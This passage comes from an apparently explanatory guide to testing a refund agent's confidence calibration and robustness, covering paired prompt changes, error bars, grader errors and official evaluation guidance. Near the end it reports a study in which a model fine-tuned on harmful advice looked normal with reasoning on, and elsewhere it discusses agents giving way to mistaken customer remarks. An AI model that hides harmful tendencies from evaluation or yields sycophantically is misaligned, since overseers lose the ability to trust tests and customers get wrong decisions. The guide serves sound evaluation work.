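Sahoo also argues that the training left an error that recalibration couldn't remove, because ECE after correction was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a model trained on ordinary questions. But the original model, with no extra training, had the highest corrected ECE, at 0.060.

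### Choosing a remedy

The shop can find out what is wrong by scoring past requests of the kind the agent will handle, with the same sorts of documents and customer remarks:

| At fault | Sign | What to try | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Confidence is about right, but few cases pass the threshold | Reasoning, better documents or a stronger model | More computation per request |
| Level of confidence | AUROC is well above 0.5, but confidence is too high or too low | Platt or temperature scaling | Labelled cases for each kind of prompt |
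| Discrimination | AUROC is close to 0.5 | Repeated samples or several judges; with access to the weights, a probe or calibration training | Several times the computation, or many labelled cases |

Discrimination is worth checking before fitting a correction formula, because the formula can't improve it. If mistaken customers lower the agent's accuracy, a prompt against sycophancy may help, but it can also make the agent reject customers' valid corrections. Recalibration should come last, because any remedy that changes the agent's answers or how it states confidence makes the old correction out of date.

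The shop also needs enough cases to trust the result. Shen used 200 labelled questions per task to look for thresholds that would keep the error rate below a limit, allowing for chance. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task had such a threshold when the limit was 20%, and none did when it was 10%. If no threshold passes such a check, the shop should keep sending the requests to a person.

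## Which robustness tests to run before an agent acts on its confidence

A confidence threshold that works on ordinary requests can fail when a customer states an opinion or a document is out of date. Before the refund agent acts alone, the shop should run it on past requests, changing one thing in the prompt at a time, and count the wrong refunds it would have issued.

### Setting up the test

The shop starts by naming the action, the harm a mistake would do and the confidence threshold that follows from that harm. "Handling refunds" is too broad, because mistakenly sending a $20 refund and mistakenly closing a customer's account do different amounts of harm. If a mistake loses 99 points instead of 9, the threshold rises from 90% to 99%. The shop should write down the threshold and the pass mark before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to choose a mark the agent already meets.

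It then collects past requests whose correct outcome it knows from payment records or a careful review. The sample should contain each kind of request, including disputed ones, in the same proportion as real requests. Rare but expensive kinds need extra cases, scored separately.

The shop can use some of the requests to adjust the prompt and threshold, but it needs to keep the rest untouched until the final test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the EU, suggests starting with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With that split, a final test of 500 requests requires about 1,700 to 2,500 requests in total. But the guidance calls the split a rule of thumb, and a shop that tunes little can keep most of its requests for the final test. Requests from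 the same customer belong in the same set, because otherwise the final test contains near copies of cases the shop has already tuned on. If the shop changes the agent after seeing the final results, it needs fresh requests for the next final test.

### Running the baseline twice

The shop should first run every request twice with nothing changed, because a model's answers vary by chance. The International Network notes that outputs still vary at a temperature of zero, where the model picks its most probable token each time, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

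Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this comparison a null test because two samples from the same model should show no average difference. Kaplan also cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version, asked again, gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

A test also has to be able to detect a failure. Kaplan checked this by fine-tuning models on known shares of harmful advice and confirming that the measurements changed. The shop can run an easier check, for example by planting a false expiry date in the warranty record that the agent looks up. Almost any agent should use that date, so if no answers change, the agent probably never received it.

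Running each task more than twice helps show whether an agent fails on the same requests every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and calculate its success rate p. Their consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, which is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0.36 for one that succeeds in four runs out of five. If the same requests fail every time, the shop may be able to recognise that kind of request and send it to a person, but failures on different requests in each run are much harder to plan for.

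### Changing one thing at a time

Each test below changes one part of the prompt and keeps the rest the same. The tests pair every misleading cue with a helpful one, so an agent can't pass by ignoring all cues.

| Change | Counterpart | Expected response | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions | Change what they mean | Rewording changes no more than repetition does; a new meaning changes the answer | Many answers cross the threshold after rewording |
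| Raise the reasoning budget | Lower it | Confidence rises less on wrong answers than on right ones | Confidence rises as much on wrong answers |
| Add an irrelevant document | Add a relevant one of equal length | Only the relevant document has an effect | The irrelevant one changes confidence or accuracy |
| Add a document that contradicts the right one | Add an independent one that agrees with it | Confidence falls with conflict and rises with agreement | Confidence stays high despite the conflict |
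| Remove the document that settles the case | Put it back | Without it, the request goes to a person | The agent acts either way |
| Show a wrong answer as the agent's own | Show a right one, or hide the earlier answer | The agent corrects the wrong answer, and seeing an answer adds no confidence | It keeps the wrong answer or grows more confident |
| Add a mistaken opinion from the user | Add a correct one | Both move the agent as far as such users' record warrants | It gives way too easily, or ignores good corrections |
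| Add a wrong majority of other models | Add a right majority | It weighs them by accuracy and by how often they err together | It treats seven copies as seven witnesses, or ignores them all |

Ordinary calibration scores can look excellent even when an agent's confidence ignores its answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates a confidence signal based only on the difficulty of the question, which had an excellent ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83. In tests of 11 real models, verbalized confidence came close to this pattern. When the prompt's wording changed but the answer kept its meaning, confidence typically varied by only one or two points. But it also hardly changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. Its sensitivity to such changes was 0.03 on one set of questions and 0.07 on another, compared with 1 for a perfect signal in the simulation. A test of rewording alone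 would have made these signals look very robust.

If an agent uses tools, the tests should cover those too. Rabanser and colleagues make tools time out or return errors, and separately reorder the fields in a database result or change its date format. Their robustness score divides accuracy under the change by baseline accuracy, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If 50 answers turn wrong and 50 others turn right, the score is a perfect 1, although 100 customers got a different decision. The shop should count separately how many answers turn wrong and how many turn right.

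Tests of combined changes come last, because two errors can cancel each other. For example, Gemma's bias toward its own answer partly cancelled its overreaction to opposing advice. Eight changes that are each present or absent make 256 combinations, too many to test. The shop can test the ones that appear most often in its records and a few that look dangerous, such as a confident customer combined with a missing warranty page.

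### An example with 500 requests

Suppose the agent gets 400 of 500 requests right in each of two neutral runs. Between the first run and the second, 12 answers change from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The shop then adds a mistaken remark from the customer to every request. Compared with the first run, 40 answers change from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right.

That makes 55 changed answers, but about 24 would have changed anyway. The net loss is a better measure of harm, and it is 25 answers, or 5 percentage points. If b of n answers get worse and c get better, an approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy is

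(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the margin is 1.96 × √53.75 / 500, or about 2.9 points, so the true loss is probably between 2.1 and 7.9 points. For plain repetition the result is 0 ± 1.9 points.

Pairing narrows the margin considerably. If the shop had tested the remark on a different set of 500 requests, the margin would have been about 5.2 points, and a 5-point drop could have been chance. The margin also depends on the number of requests. With 100 requests and the same rates of change, it would be 6.4 points, and the shop might have reported "no significant change" for an agent with the same fault. A report of no change should therefore state how large a change the test could have missed, as Kaplan's do. The shop would need about 1,000 requests to narrow the margin to 2 points.

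### Errors among the actions

Accuracy covers all the requests, including those the agent would have passed to a person. The shop loses money only on wrong actions, so it should also count what happens above the 90% threshold, with a mistake costing nine points:

| Customer's remark | Requests acted on | Errors | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 12 | 180 |
| Mistaken | 310 | 34 | −30 |
| Correct | 350 | 8 | 270 |

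A 5-point loss in accuracy has made a useful agent slightly worse than no agent. But correct remarks help, and the shop can work out whether the agent should see such remarks. If a share q of them is correct, the agent earns 270q − 30(1 − q) points, which exceeds 180 when q is above 70%. This assumes that requests with mistaken remarks are otherwise no harder than the rest, and that customers don't learn which remarks get refunds.

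An agent that makes no errors in a test may still make them later. With a true error rate of 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 independent actions, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 actions without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1%. In general, when a test finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of actions.

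For ordinary refunds this is more than enough. The shop breaks even at an error rate of 10%, and even 20 errors in 300 actions would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 9.6%. For an action where a mistake loses 999 points, the error rate must stay below 0.1%, and establishing that takes about 3,000 actions without an error. Few shops have that many suitable cases, which is a good reason to leave such actions to a person.

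### Related cases and repeated testing

These limits assume independent cases. Three requests from one customer about the same kettle may succeed or fail together, and so may several rewordings of one request. The formula for the effective number of voters gives a rough correction. If 300 actions come in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they count as 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 150 independent actions, and the upper limit on the error rate when no errors are observed doubles to about 2%.

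*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data, including paired comparisons. Kaplan, who words most questions in six ways, calculates intervals by resampling questions, keeping all the rewordings of each question together. The shop can resample customers in the same way, keeping each customer's data together.

Running the same requests again can't fully replace collecting new ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report summary from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. Extra runs improve both estimates by averaging out the agent's randomness, but only new requests reduce the uncertainty about whether the shop happened to pick easy ones.

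Testing many changes also makes a false alarm more likely. If none of the eight changes had any effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 34% chance of flagging at least one. With three scores per change, treated as independent, the chance is 71%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With eight tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The mistaken remark has a p-value of about 0.001, so its effect remains significant. The correction must cover every comparison the shop made, including those it found uninteresting.

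Correcting for multiple tests makes failures harder to detect. For a shop whose agent issues refunds, missing a failure is worse than a false alarm, because it leads to wrong refunds rather than another test. The shop should use Holm's method to decide which effects are real, but approve the agent only if the upper limit on its error rate is low enough.

### Errors by the grader

If another model marks the agent's answers, its mistakes distort the results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this using the grader's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects:

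true accuracy ≈ (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, a grader that accepts 90% of correct actions and rejects 70% of wrong ones would report 78% accuracy without the remark and 75% with it, so a real drop of 5 points would look like 3. The distortion is worse among confident actions, because nearly all of them are correct. Of the 300 confident actions without a remark, the grader would wrongly reject about 29 of the 288 correct ones and catch about 8 of the 12 errors. The shop would count 37 errors instead of 12 and reject a good agent as overconfident.

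Errors in the answer key can also make agents look worse at judging themselves. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports this effect in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, self-assessment scores improved for almost every agent.

To use the correction, the shop also needs people to label some cases. In one setting, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 such cases for an interval 10 points wide. That is precise enough for overall accuracy but too wide for an error rate of 4%, so people should check all 300 actions themselves or compare them with payment records. The formula also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes in every condition, so the grader shouldn't see the customer's remark. If the remark sways both the agent and the grader, the test will miss the agent's error.

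Marking responses with a simple program can cause larger errors. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that five small models' measured accuracy on science questions fell from 71–90% to 10–20% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The program looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, but the models had put it elsewhere. Changing only the marking method raised measured accuracy by more than 60 percentage points on average. A tester who hadn't read some of the responses could easily have concluded that reasoning made the models much less accurate.

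### How much wording alone matters

Studies disagree about the effect of wording partly because they vary different things. Rewording the request for confidence often has little effect on average. *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's calibration hardly changed across four versions of the prompt and several confidence scales. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for confidence in two ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

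Neither result shows that an agent would take the same actions. ECE can stay the same while confidence in individual answers rises and falls, and correlation can be high even if one wording consistently gives lower numbers. Models also tend to give round numbers, so a shift from 90% to 85% can move many requests below a 90% threshold at once. This may be why equivalent prompts moved some answers across a threshold in the DeepSeek and Sonnet tests.

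Other changes of wording have much larger effects, at least in small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text it applied to. This lowered the accuracy of all five main models by 6 to 47 points in tasks such as sorting news items by topic, but made little difference on reasoning questions. With one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B also failed to give a readable confidence in more than 95% of cases on three of the five datasets. The shop should count such responses as requests for a person, because dropping them would make the agent look better than it is.

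How an answer is written can affect a model's confidence more than whether it is right. Kim and Kang gave small models ready-made answers to rate. Confidence was 11 points higher for a standard form of a right answer than for another accepted form, but only about 6 points higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong one. A confidence threshold set on an agent's own answers therefore may not suit a model that checks somebody else's.

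If rewording moves many requests across the threshold, the shop can phrase each request in several ways and combine the results. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers across paraphrases improved calibration, though each extra paraphrase requires another run.

### Official guidance

Official guidance supports most of the general method but includes little on confidence. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. In its comment, Princeton University points out that the draft doesn't include asking an agent for its confidence and comparing it with what happened. Princeton recommends adding this, along with repeated runs and deliberate changes to prompts and tools.

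The International Network's July guidance builds on that draft. It advises testers to run each item several times, check automated graders against people, and choose the number of items by calculating what size of effect they could detect. It does not cover agents and refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues, among others. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test.

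NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, covers agents. It describes four stages for designing a test around an organisation's own aims, so the shop still has to choose the tests of confidence itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also started to test models on data their developers can't see in advance, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

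### Testing again after a change

A pass applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and settings tested. The shop should test again after changing the model, the wording of an instruction, the search tool or the reasoning budget. It should record the full combination with every run, along with the model's provider, because the International Network warns that the same model can perform differently across providers.

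Models can also change without a new name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A shop that can't keep its model on one version should repeat the neutral baseline regularly, and rerun all the tests if the answers differ more than they did between the original two runs.

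In Kaplan's own experiment, Qwen3.5-9B received further training on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on it looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. The study measured traits such as willingness to accept oversight, not confidence, but an agent's calibration could also depend on the reasoning setting in a way that testing only one setting would miss. If the shop might reduce reasoning to save money, it should test the agent at the reduced setting first.

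### What to do when a test fails

Raising the threshold helps if the new errors have lower confidence than the correct actions. Suppose that, in the test with mistaken remarks, a threshold of 95% leaves 220 actions, 8 of them errors. With one point gained per correct action and nine lost per error, the agent earns 212 − 72 = 140 points instead of losing 30. If the errors are as confident as the correct actions, a higher threshold mostly removes correct actions.

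Removing the cue is better when it adds little even in its helpful form. A program can remove the remark "I'm sure it's still under guarantee" and keep the purchase date. In the example, removing such remarks is worthwhile if fewer than 70% of them are correct. The shop can't remove a cue that carries the facts, such as the warranty page, but it can stop out-of-date pages from reaching the agent.

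An independent check is useful when the agent is confidently wrong. A lookup in the sales records is a much better check than a second copy of the same model, because it doesn't share the model's mistakes. The shop should run the same tests on the agent and the check together, since the check may also reject valid refunds.

If none of this brings the upper limit on the error rate below the acceptable rate, people should keep reviewing the requests, though perhaps not all of them. An agent that fails only when two warranty pages disagree can still act on other requests if a program reliably detects the disagreement and sends the affected requests to a person.
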